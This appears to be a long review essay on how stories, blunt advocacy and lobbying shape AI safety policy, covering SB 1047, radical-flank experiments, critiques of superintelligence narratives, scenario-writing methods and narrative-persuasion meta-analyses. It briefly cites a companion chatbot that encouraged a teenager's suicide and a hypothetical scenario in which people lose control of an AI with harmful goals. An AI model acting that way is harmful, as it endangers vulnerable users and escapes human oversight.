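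Soares thinks that hedging also makes people suspicious, and his example is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI could cause human extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. As he describes it, the bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. Legislators weakened it further before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who had helped to write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder bill might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He reasons that someone who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance that it would entrench the big technology companies. To Soares, this showed that politicians saw an attempt to regulate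 an ordinary industry.

Soares concedes that the episode fits both readings. It is weak evidence for his own, because Cruz and Vance had no vote on a California bill and were talking about AI regulation in general. In a later online discussion, he recalled thinking that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. If his memory is right, he and his friend were partly judging the bill by different goals, since his friend wanted a law and Soares wanted to widen what legislators would discuss.

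His newer evidence in the MIRI essay is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not yet do so in public. So bluntness may have persuaded some politicians, or revealed that they already agreed, without making it safe for them to say so publicly.

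ControlAI, a campaign group, has tried the blunt approach on a larger scale. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, by the person who devised its lobbying plan, says that experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and binding rules. It also reports that in little more than a year ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on those subjects, and that 112 backed its campaign. A critic replied that only 35 of them sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. The signatures do suggest that a British politician can endorse a statement about extinction without much risk, which is roughly what it means for an idea to be inside the window. But ControlAI gave no comparable group of lawmakers a cautious briefing, so its results can't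 show that bluntness worked better.

### Whether anyone can steer the window

Davidmanheim (2026), in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, also favours saying what one believes, but he doubts that campaigners can predict how their words will affect the window. They would have to know how different audiences will react, how opponents and journalists will respond to those reactions, and how institutions will respond to all of them, while other players make their own plans. He compares this with financial markets, where prices move but few people can profit from broad theories about where they will go next. Past successes make the task look easier than it is, because it was easy to tell a neat story about how opinion had shifted once most people supported gay marriage, and people rarely write about slogans that failed.

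His main example is "Defund the Police", which American activists took up in 2020 after the murder of George Floyd. On his account, they expected moderate reforms, such as moving some police money to social services, to look centrist next to an extreme demand. This is the "false extreme" tactic from Glenn Beck's thriller. But Republican strategists attached the slogan to Democrats everywhere, and moderate Democrats spent two years disowning a position most of them had never held. The slogan polled badly even among Black voters who strongly supported the policies behind it.

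People who hold back for strategic reasons can lose control of their message too. Davidmanheim says many effective altruists spent years talking about AI in soft, technical terms because they thought talk of extinction would sound alarmist. Newcomers learned the soft version, and when better AI suddenly made the public curious, the movement was poorly prepared to state its real fears. Euphemisms also damage trust between allies, who fall out when they discover they meant different things. He admits that this history is the kind of after-the-fact story he distrusts, and that much of the early work on credibility seems to have helped.

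One commenter objected that many people who said "defund the police" meant it. A milder slogan would have misrepresented their views for strategic reasons, so accusing them of playing games may just be a way of disagreeing with them about policing. Davidmanheim answered that some leaders had openly said they wanted to force a national conversation, and that he was criticising the plan's effectiveness, not the position. Another reader said that an effective altruist had once advised him to stay away from an event with British policymakers because his views sounded too crazy. Davidmanheim did not think the advice obviously wrong. This is a large concession for someone who recommends candour, because policymakers are the people campaigners most need to reach.

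Davidmanheim's argument counts heavily against a film intended to make a ban acceptable ten years from now, because so much has to go right before then. It also counts against part of Soares's case, since Soares asked readers to order his book early in the hope of breaking open the Overton window, which depends on a forecast of how the public will react. Davidmanheim accepts that planning can work when the audience is well defined, the chain of causes is short and feedback comes quickly. A briefing for a legislative committee meets those conditions much better than a television series.

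tlevin, in *tlevin's shortform*, draws a more cautious lesson. Radical proposals can make their supporters and allies look unreasonable, whereas a small reform is hard to reverse once it passes, and it makes the next request smaller. That would favour the friend's reading of SB 1047. tlevin knew of little systematic evidence either way.

### Experiments on the radical flank effect

Social scientists have tested part of this question by studying radical flanks, the factions of a movement with more extreme demands or methods than the rest. These factions could increase support for the moderates by making them look reasonable, or reduce it by discrediting the whole cause. Either result is called a radical flank effect.

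Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied the first group's demands and tactics. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it. The two experiments used different rating scales, so the columns below can't be compared.

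| First group's tactics and demands | Support for moderate group, animal rights | Support for moderate group, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Overall, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one. Each difference is about *d* = 0.14, which means that a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics had about a 54% chance of rating the moderates higher than someone who had not. Participants also saw the moderates' methods as less extreme after reading about the radicals, which suggests that the contrast between the two groups produced the effect.

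Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This result matters most for AI, because a group that marches peacefully for a ban on superintelligence combines moderate tactics with radical demands. Support for the moderates was slightly higher when they appeared beside a group with that combination than beside a wholly moderate one. But with roughly 280 people per condition in one experiment and 410 in the other, chance could easily produce gaps that small. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that calling for a ban will make mandatory safety standards look mild.

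In the animal rights experiment, radical demands cut support for the group making them from 4.46 to 2.53, a loss eight times the size of the moderates' gain from radical tactics. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policies, but the benefit they measured was greater support for a moderate group, which doesn't necessarily make any policy safer for a politician to back. The design may also exaggerate this benefit, because participants read about the two groups back to back, which sharpens the contrast.

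Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, looked for the effect outside an experiment. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies also rose, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. The surveys also found weak signs of polarisation, in that greater awareness tended to go with more support for those policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and less among people who did not.

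A United Nations climate conference took place during the same fortnight. Social Change Lab thinks news coverage of it probably explains the general rise in support for climate policies. But it doubts the conference explains the link between the two groups, because greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. However, people were not randomly assigned to hear about the protest, so someone who started following environmental news that week might have learned more about both groups.

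Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Activist's Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, found that extreme protest reduces popular support for a movement. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* summarises research in which a radical flank increased support for the moderates in one study, but only reduced support for the radicals in a second, perhaps because participants in the second read that the two groups had once been united and then split. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gain public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. Any benefit from a radical flank may therefore depend on whether moderates disown the radicals, which the radicals don't control.

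### Movements and forgetting

Organisers give movements much of the credit for widening the Overton window. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US to campaign for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, thinks other people don't because they forget that their own views changed. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that almost none of the older people around her supported gay marriage in 2000. She says that people like them now sincerely remember having been on the winning side all along.

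She attributes this to people remembering where they stood relative to others but forgetting the position itself. Suppose a woman supported civil unions but not gay marriage in 2000, and thought of herself as more tolerant than average. Twenty years later, the average person supports gay marriage. She remembers being more tolerant than average, so she assumes she always supported it. This forgetting helps make a change permanent, because hardly anyone remembers a respectable case for going back. But it also makes old victories look inevitable and new ones impossible. When Elmore began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible. About three years later, she sees public concern about AI, the respectability of extinction risk and governments' willingness to intervene all shifting rapidly.

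The window moved while PauseAI was campaigning, but that doesn't show that PauseAI moved it. Such claims are harder to check if Elmore's theory is right that people forget their old views, because they then can't reliably report years later what changed their minds, whether they credit a protest or a film. Researchers would need answers recorded at the time.

Other organisers want a much broader movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. McCoy would start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which worry far more people than extinction does. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a coalition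 that takes on every issue will eventually drop extinction risk, and that a badly run popular movement could squander the experts' credibility. The data-centre moratoriums that draw crowds, for example, may be poor policy. McCoy's plan would therefore build political power quickly, but might not direct it at superintelligence.

### Meetings with officials

Advocates can also appeal directly to policymakers. The head of a French think tank argued in 2026 that the main shortage in AI safety is political will, not research. Governments have yet to require even cheap measures that experts have long recommended, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy what they need to make a dangerous virus. On this view, between 100 and 1,000 people largely determine how much political will there is, and most of them have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI.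 A disaster wouldn't necessarily alert them, because officials can't recognise a warning sign unless they already know what to look for.

The director thinks campaigners waste many of the chances they do get. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk, because the organisations feared officials would stop reading if it did. Soares found the same fault in SB 1047. The director's think tank declined to sign the joint submission and sent its own, though the director accepts that a first meeting sometimes calls for tact.

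A single meeting is unlikely to achieve much. The director cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best-tested methods of persuasion, moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is two points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25. The attitudes of a minister's adviser with twenty other priorities may move even less, so the director wants officials to hear the same warning repeatedly from independent people. Cox makes a similar claim about repeated exposure to an idea in fiction. The director's argument is compatible with using stories, and the director would like more scenarios, each written for a particular audience such as national security officials.

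The director, whose organisation meets officials, has an obvious interest in this conclusion and says so openly. The director also concedes that the effects of advocacy are mostly hard to trace. Overton's model suggests a further difficulty, which is that a minister persuaded by a briefing still has to face voters who never heard it.

### The storytellers' reply

Storytellers answer that argument reaches only people who are already willing to listen. A politician who accepts a briefing on extinction, or a reader who buys a book about it, is already curious. Transformer makes a similar complaint from the organisers' side, describing the AI safety field as "mostly talking to itself". *What if the Precipice was a science fiction anthology?* cites the success of the *Terminator* films as a sign that stories can interest people who would never choose to read about AI alignment. Its author admits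 that the wish to read such an anthology came first and the justification came afterwards.

Keiran Harris described two ways to reach such people when he interviewed Cox for 80,000 Hours. He had written a pilot for *Bequest*, a dark and violent drama in which the characters start a grant-making foundation about halfway through. Viewers would watch for the plot and learn about effective giving without trying, much as fans of *Mad Men* learn about advertising. He expected only about 1% to 4% of viewers to pick up the important ideas. He also outlined a Christmas film in which Santa worries about children in the distant future. Cox called the idea "diabolical" and said she loved a Trojan horse.

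Even 1% of an audience of 10 million is 100,000 people, far more than any lobbyist will ever meet. But Soares's objection to hedging could also be made against a Trojan horse, because viewers who notice a hidden message may trust it less than one stated openly. Plain argument can also reach people who aren't already convinced. John Sherman, who now runs a group that warns the public about AI, told Transformer that he had worked in television and video for decades and knew nothing about the subject until he came across a 2023 article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky said plainly that everyone on Earth would die.

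ControlAI's experience supports the case for storytelling, probably more than *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* was meant to. According to the paper, persuading people is the easiest step, and it is harder to get their attention, inform them and find something they can do. ControlAI tries to get attention by advertising to the public and cold-emailing politicians. An email may be enough to get a meeting with a legislator, whose job includes listening to people with causes. Most voters have no such duty, and a film has a better chance of holding their attention for two hours.

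## The view that stories about superintelligence mislead policy

A film that holds voters' attention can also leave them with a false picture of AI. Critics of stories about superintelligence mostly agree with Cox that stories influence politics, which is why these stories worry them. Some argue that the stories serve the companies building AI and make one future look inevitable. Others think they mislead lawmakers about the technology and so lead to the wrong laws. Some critics, including people who fear superintelligence themselves, also object that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true.

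Most of the critics write about "narratives", a much looser category than novels and films. It can include a chief executive's testimony to Congress or an assumption that engineers share. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) holds that common narratives shape how societies negotiate over technology, but it leaves out primarily fictional ones. The critics' evidence therefore bears only indirectly on a project like *Ada*.

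### Who gains from the story

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He points out that the loudest warnings come from people who are building the technology, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Warning of catastrophe makes them look indispensable, he argues, and they justify enormous spending and deflect democratic oversight by claiming that only they can be trusted to win the race.

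O'Sullivan describes a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Executives and futurists keep repeating that human-level AI is five to 20 years away, which is soon enough to justify investment now and far enough off to postpone accountability. Journalists report each new model as a step towards it. Investors then put in money, researchers move to the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. Work on other kinds of AI loses staff and funding, which helps make the prediction come true. Cox relies on repetition to get neglected ideas discussed, but O'Sullivan thinks it can also narrow the Overton window, because people who believe superintelligence is inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

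O'Sullivan also argues that the story draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements and content moderators traumatised by viewing abuse. His legal evidence is that governments have directed their political energy at hypothetical future systems. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 mentioned labour and civil rights but put its strongest obligations on models trained with computing power above certain thresholds, and Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared, and O'Sullivan concedes that the European Union's AI Act does regulate present harms. One experiment tested whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about those harms and found no such effect among members of the public.

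The argument about motives is weaker than it looks. Claire Boine (2026) notes in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that OpenAI's founders set out to build human-level AI, and that most early employees joined because they believed in the mission. Many people who tell this story also oppose the companies' interests. Soares and Elmore campaign to stop the development of more powerful systems, and a halt would wipe out much of the companies' value. Who benefits from a prediction is also poor evidence about whether it is true. O'Sullivan is right that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century, but a forecast that has been wrong for 70 years can still come true.

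His complaint about inevitability is harder to dismiss, and at least one person inside the industry shares it. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who charged that the scenario made frightening outcomes more likely by presenting them as unavoidable and "burying leverage points for action". A writer can avoid this by showing people making a different choice. The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, did so in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

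O'Sullivan's remedies include requiring developers to show that their systems are safe before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many campaigners who warn of extinction want much the same. He would justify these policies with a different argument, about who should control a powerful technology, and they would make sense to him even if superintelligence never arrived.

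### What stories have done to AI law

Boine gives the most detailed account of how a narrative might end up in legislation. In March 2016 more than 200 million people watched AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, where authorities banned live coverage. Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that prompted the US space programme.

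American commentators took up the comparison. A 2018 article in *Wired* described an "AI Cold War", and in 2021 a commission set up by Congress warned that the Go match had shocked other nations into action but not the United States. The commission recommended heavy spending on domestic chip factories, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion in subsidies. In Boine's view, the Cold War story made export controls seem natural and cooperation on safety naive. She adds that China's plan never mentioned the United States, and that Canada had published a national strategy four months before China's plan.

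This shows that officials used the story, but not how much difference it made. China's national plan came only two months after the match against Ke Jie, too soon for that match to have prompted it from scratch, though it came 16 months after the match against Lee. The United States also had a reason to subsidise chip factories regardless of any analogy, since one company in Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China, made most of the world's advanced chips.

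Her other case is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters had in mind a series of scandals from about 2016 on. Amazon had built a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and a Dutch algorithm had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The draft therefore concentrated on high-stakes uses such as hiring, credit and policing. In November 2022, while the law was still going through, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which fitted none of the draft's categories. There was still little evidence of harm from such systems, so lawmakers turned to the AI safety community, which had been following OpenAI for years.

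Many in that community believed that AI becomes more capable, and so more dangerous, as developers use more computing power to train it. They proposed a threshold based on computing power. Under the final law, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Boine objects that companion chatbots can escape both sets of rules. They don't make decisions about jobs or credit, and some may need less than a hundredth of that computing power. Yet a 14-year-old boy formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot persona and killed himself after it encouraged him to.

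This is good evidence that lawmakers overlook harms that don't fit the picture in their heads. But the drafters who were thinking about biased algorithms, the kind of present harm O'Sullivan wants lawmakers to concentrate on, overlooked companion chatbots too. The belief about computing power also isn't a story in the ordinary sense. Boine's definition of a story is almost as broad as Cox's and includes theories and mental models, so her cases are weak evidence about what a novel could do. She wants policymakers to choose their stories more carefully rather than give them up, because she thinks "a story will always fill the gap" when a technology is obscure and its definition unstable.

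### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) say that AI is better understood as a tool like electricity or the internet than as a separate species. They think utopian and apocalyptic accounts both make the mistake of treating it as a species. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions can stay in control of AI and that its effects will take decades, though those effects may still be large, as electricity's were.

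Their main reason is that a new capability takes time to affect society, because someone has to turn it into a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give the example of radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. A health ministry that had acted on Hinton's prediction would have caused a shortage of radiologists.

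The policy at stake is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities in few hands, as treaties try to do with nuclear weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the comparison fails because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep capabilities scarce, governments would have to license releases and restrict open models, which anyone can download, and then keep tightening the rules. These controls would concentrate power, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat them when society had no other defences.

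Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against cyberattacks, this means paying people to find flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power grids fix them. Against engineered viruses, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which campaigners worried about extinction also want. In a review on Jotwell, a site where academics recommend one another's work, a law scholar points out that the two oppose only safety laws they consider overly aggressive. Their example is SB 1047, the California bill that Soares thought too weak.

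Drastic restrictions would make things "much worse", according to Narayanan and Kapoor, if AI turns out to be normal. That condition is the crux. Let *p* be the probability that AI is heading towards a superintelligence that people can't control, *B* the benefit of restrictions if it is, and *C* their cost if it isn't. Restrictions are worth having when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when:

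*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If the benefit, *B*, is nine times the cost, *p* has to exceed only 10%, so someone who thinks AI is probably normal could still favour restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that *B* is small, because restrictions that gain a few months don't prevent a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project disputes most of their premises in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people could control advanced AI safely without first aligning its goals with theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

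They also refuse to write scenarios of their own. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their follow-up, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and his co-authors keep asking them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045 and regard the lack of an answer as a defect. They answer that a technology's social effects emerge from what people do with it, so nobody can foresee them in detail. Their best evidence is an account of the years to 2026 that Kokotajlo published in 2021. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that those about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way. This is one forecaster's record, but it matters for policy because a scenario can show which laws would help only if its predictions about voters, companies and governments are right.

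People who call AI normal are also telling others what to expect. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the futures imagined by MIRI, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees technology as the engine of human progress, and by DAIR, a research institute that wants communities' needs to guide technology. Each has a view of where technology leads and who should steer it. Critics of superintelligence stories therefore can't claim to reason without a story of their own.

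### Why detail misleads

The conjunction fallacy, which Harms listed among the reasons that fiction persuades, is a particular problem for scenarios because readers treat them as forecasts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked a second group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion was only one of the ways relations could break down.

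A scenario's probability falls quickly as steps are added. In a made-up example, a scenario about AI has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has about a 33% chance of happening.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that everything so far has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A company automates most of its AI research | 80% | 80% |
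| 2. A rival country comes close to catching up | 80% | 64% |
| 3. The government decides not to slow down | 80% | 51% |
| 4. The company fails to notice that its system has harmful goals | 80% | 41% |
| 5. People lose control of the system | 80% | 33% |

A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has about a one-in-three chance of coming true (0.8^5 = 0.328). Readers who find every step plausible may conclude that the ending is probable. Real scenarios also contain dates, names and meetings, each of which lowers the probability further.

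A sceptic can also misuse this calculation, making almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and forgetting that early ones may make later ones much more likely. If the last four steps each had a 95% chance once the first had happened, the chance of all five would be 65%. The 33% figure also covers only this particular story, and people could lose control of AI in other ways. *Burdensome Details*, a short definition on the Alignment Forum, says that details about which a forecaster makes no claim "can be summed over". Suppose three separate paths all begin with automated research, and each then needs four more steps at 80%. If the paths are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 64%.

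Lawmakers should therefore favour measures that work on many paths. A law that helps only if all five steps happen as written has a 33% chance of being useful, while a law that makes automated research safer has an 80% chance of applying.

The 1982 experiment also offers storytellers some encouragement. Each forecaster saw only one question, so those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a crisis that the others hadn't considered. A story can alert people to a path they had overlooked, even though it can also make them overrate that path.

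### Treating films as evidence

Yudkowsky gave a related warning in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, the first response more than half the time was a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He complained that people who knew these stories were fiction still reasoned from them as they would from historical cases. They would object that building a very smart AI had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if that war had really happened on another planet.

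A novelist has to choose one sequence of events, so they can't assign probabilities to many possible futures as a forecaster should. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft with a weapon that has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being a crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black disc. Characters can be unsure what will happen next, but the author has to decide.

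He thinks most of the damage happens before anyone asks whether a film is realistic. If there were 2^100 possible futures, picking out the right one would take 100 yes-or-no answers, and the first 98 would narrow the field to four. Nearly all the work therefore goes into finding the few possibilities worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has let a scriptwriter choose which possibility to discuss, and the scriptwriter chose it to entertain. The film also shapes the debate by bringing to mind armies of robots and a long war that humans might win, but not a system so capable that there would be no contest.

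Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about computer-enhanced brains, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

His warning counts against Cox's hope that familiarity will improve public debate, since the *Terminator* films made dangerous AI familiar but, in his view, harder to think about. It doesn't support dismissing the danger, because he considers the real risk worse than the one in the films. O'Sullivan remarks that the superintelligence scenario echoes Asimov and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. The resemblance may explain the idea's appeal, but anyone who rejects a forecast because it sounds like a film is also drawing a conclusion about the world from fiction.

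### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project replies that people who argue in the abstract also rely on stories but don't write them down. An official who proposes retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI is assuming that they will move into new kinds of job, as workers did in past waves of automation. If AI can do the new jobs too, that story is wrong, and the official may not notice until someone writes it down.

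The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes doing this deliberately. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. The writer describes how events would probably unfold without the policy.
2. The writer then introduces the policy, specifying who adopts it and what they have to do.
3. At each point the writer asks what happens next, and has every company and government pursue its own interests. If one of them passes up an obvious advantage, the story has to explain why.
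4. Critics change the assumptions. They might suppose that AI is much harder to align than expected, or that a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator.
5. If the policy no longer solves the problem, the writer revises it and starts again.

The group's best example is a mistake it made while drafting the scenario that became *AI 2040*. It had the United States and China agree to pause development, then realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and it says this changed which policies it now recommends. Someone could have spotted the gap without writing a story, but a slogan such as "negotiate a pause" makes it easy to miss.

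Other proposals run into trouble at different points:

| Proposal | What the writer has to work out | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Develop advanced AI democratically and multinationally | Who decides what, and how? | The proposer may have no plan beyond approving of democracy |
| Beat China to human-level AI | What would the United States do with a one-year lead? | Winning may achieve nothing lasting |
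| Make developers liable for harm | Would a company slow down if it doubted its system's safety but had a rival two months behind? | The threat of lawsuits may not outweigh the race |

The AI Futures Project claims only that a policy should pass this test, which it compares to requiring a blueprint from a builder who bids for a contract. A bad blueprint can rule a builder out, but a good one isn't enough to win the job. A plan that works in one plausible story may fail in others. The arithmetic of the five steps applies to rescues as well as disasters, so a pause that needs five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, will probably fail.

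A policy's failure in a scenario isn't conclusive either, because the result depends on the future the writer chose. Developer liability looks useless if two racing companies are about to lose control of their systems, but much better if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, since courts would still be there to make the developers pay. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and says that scenarios at least let people argue about which future is more plausible. One reader of its post objected to the rule that governments in a scenario pursue their interests, saying that real leaders act on ego and whim.

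Detail is a problem for this method too. The group warns that people rate events as more likely when they can imagine them easily, so someone who spends months writing a scenario may come to believe it. A scenario also can't easily express doubt, since no novelist would write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Inference Magazine found large uncertainties behind the narrative of *AI 2027*. One of the scenario's forecasters gave an 80% range of two weeks to 18 months for how long AI would take to master one skill, and one month to four years for it to become fast and cheap enough.

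Using several scenarios reduces this danger. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, written for European policymakers, sets 20 policy options against five futures, ranging from a plateau in progress to AI systems that automate their own improvement. Britain's Government Office for Science published its own set in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). A policy that works in every scenario is safer than one that suits a single story, but only if the scenarios include the future that arrives. The EU could have tested the AI Act against five scenarios about biased algorithms and five about superintelligence and still missed the companion chatbots.

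## Whether stories change attitudes, by what process and for how long

Cox and O'Sullivan disagree about whether stories help or harm AI policy, but both assume that stories change what people think. Researchers have tested this in many randomised experiments, mostly about health and prejudice. On average, stories shift people's views somewhat towards their message, though probably only a little more than a plain account of the same facts would. It is less clear how stories do this, or whether they also change what people think others accept.

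### What each explanation predicts

Transportation is the absorption of a person's attention, imagination and feelings in a story. If transportation is what makes stories persuasive, the most absorbed people should change their minds the most, and a list of facts should persuade less because hardly anyone becomes absorbed in one. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, also predict that the effect will grow in the weeks after reading, because readers discount a claim they know came from a novel but may forget the source sooner than the claim.

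When people notice that someone is trying to persuade them, they counterargue, meaning they think of objections to the message as they take it in. A gripping plot may stop them noticing. If so, stories should have their biggest advantage among people who start out opposed, because they have the most objections to raise. The effect might also fade quickly. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion, opinions last when people have thought hard about the arguments for them, and readers caught up in a plot usually haven't done this.

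Identifying with a character means seeing events from that character's point of view. Audiences may also copy a character who does well. If stories persuade this way, the choice of characters matters a great deal, and stories should be especially good at changing attitudes to groups of people. A film with a lovable robot might make viewers fonder of machines even if its plot warned against them.

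Psychological closeness is how near and relevant an event feels to a person's own life. A story that works by increasing it should most affect people who had never seen how the issue concerned them.

Cox relies on the mere-exposure effect, which predicts that people grow to like something more as they encounter it more often, whatever the format, and even if the story presents it as a menace.

| Process | Who should change most | Should a story beat a plain account? | What should happen over time |
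|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | People absorbed in the story | Yes | The effect lasts or grows |
| Reduced counterarguing | People who start out opposed | Yes, if they don't notice the attempt to persuade | The effect may fade quickly |
| Identification | People who feel for the characters | Yes, if the plain account has no characters | No firm prediction |
| Psychological closeness | People who hadn't seen the issue as relevant | Only if the story brings the issue closer | No firm prediction |
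| Mere exposure | People who meet the idea most often | No | The effect grows with each encounter |

### How far stories move people

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled studies of whether people who encounter a story end up closer to its message. The correlation was .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour. These convert to *d* values between 0.35 and 0.47, or about 9 to 12 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25. The effect didn't depend on the medium or the research design, but it seemed to depend on other differences between the studies that Braddock and Dillard could not identify.

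A newer and larger meta-analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), gives somewhat lower figures. It covers 377 findings from 77 experiments on radio, television and film, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. In 63 of the experiments, the comparison group received nothing or something unrelated. The table shows the average effects in SDs, with the range of true averages that would fit the data reasonably well.

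| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Priorities (how important an issue seems) | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Perceived norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |
| All outcomes together | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |

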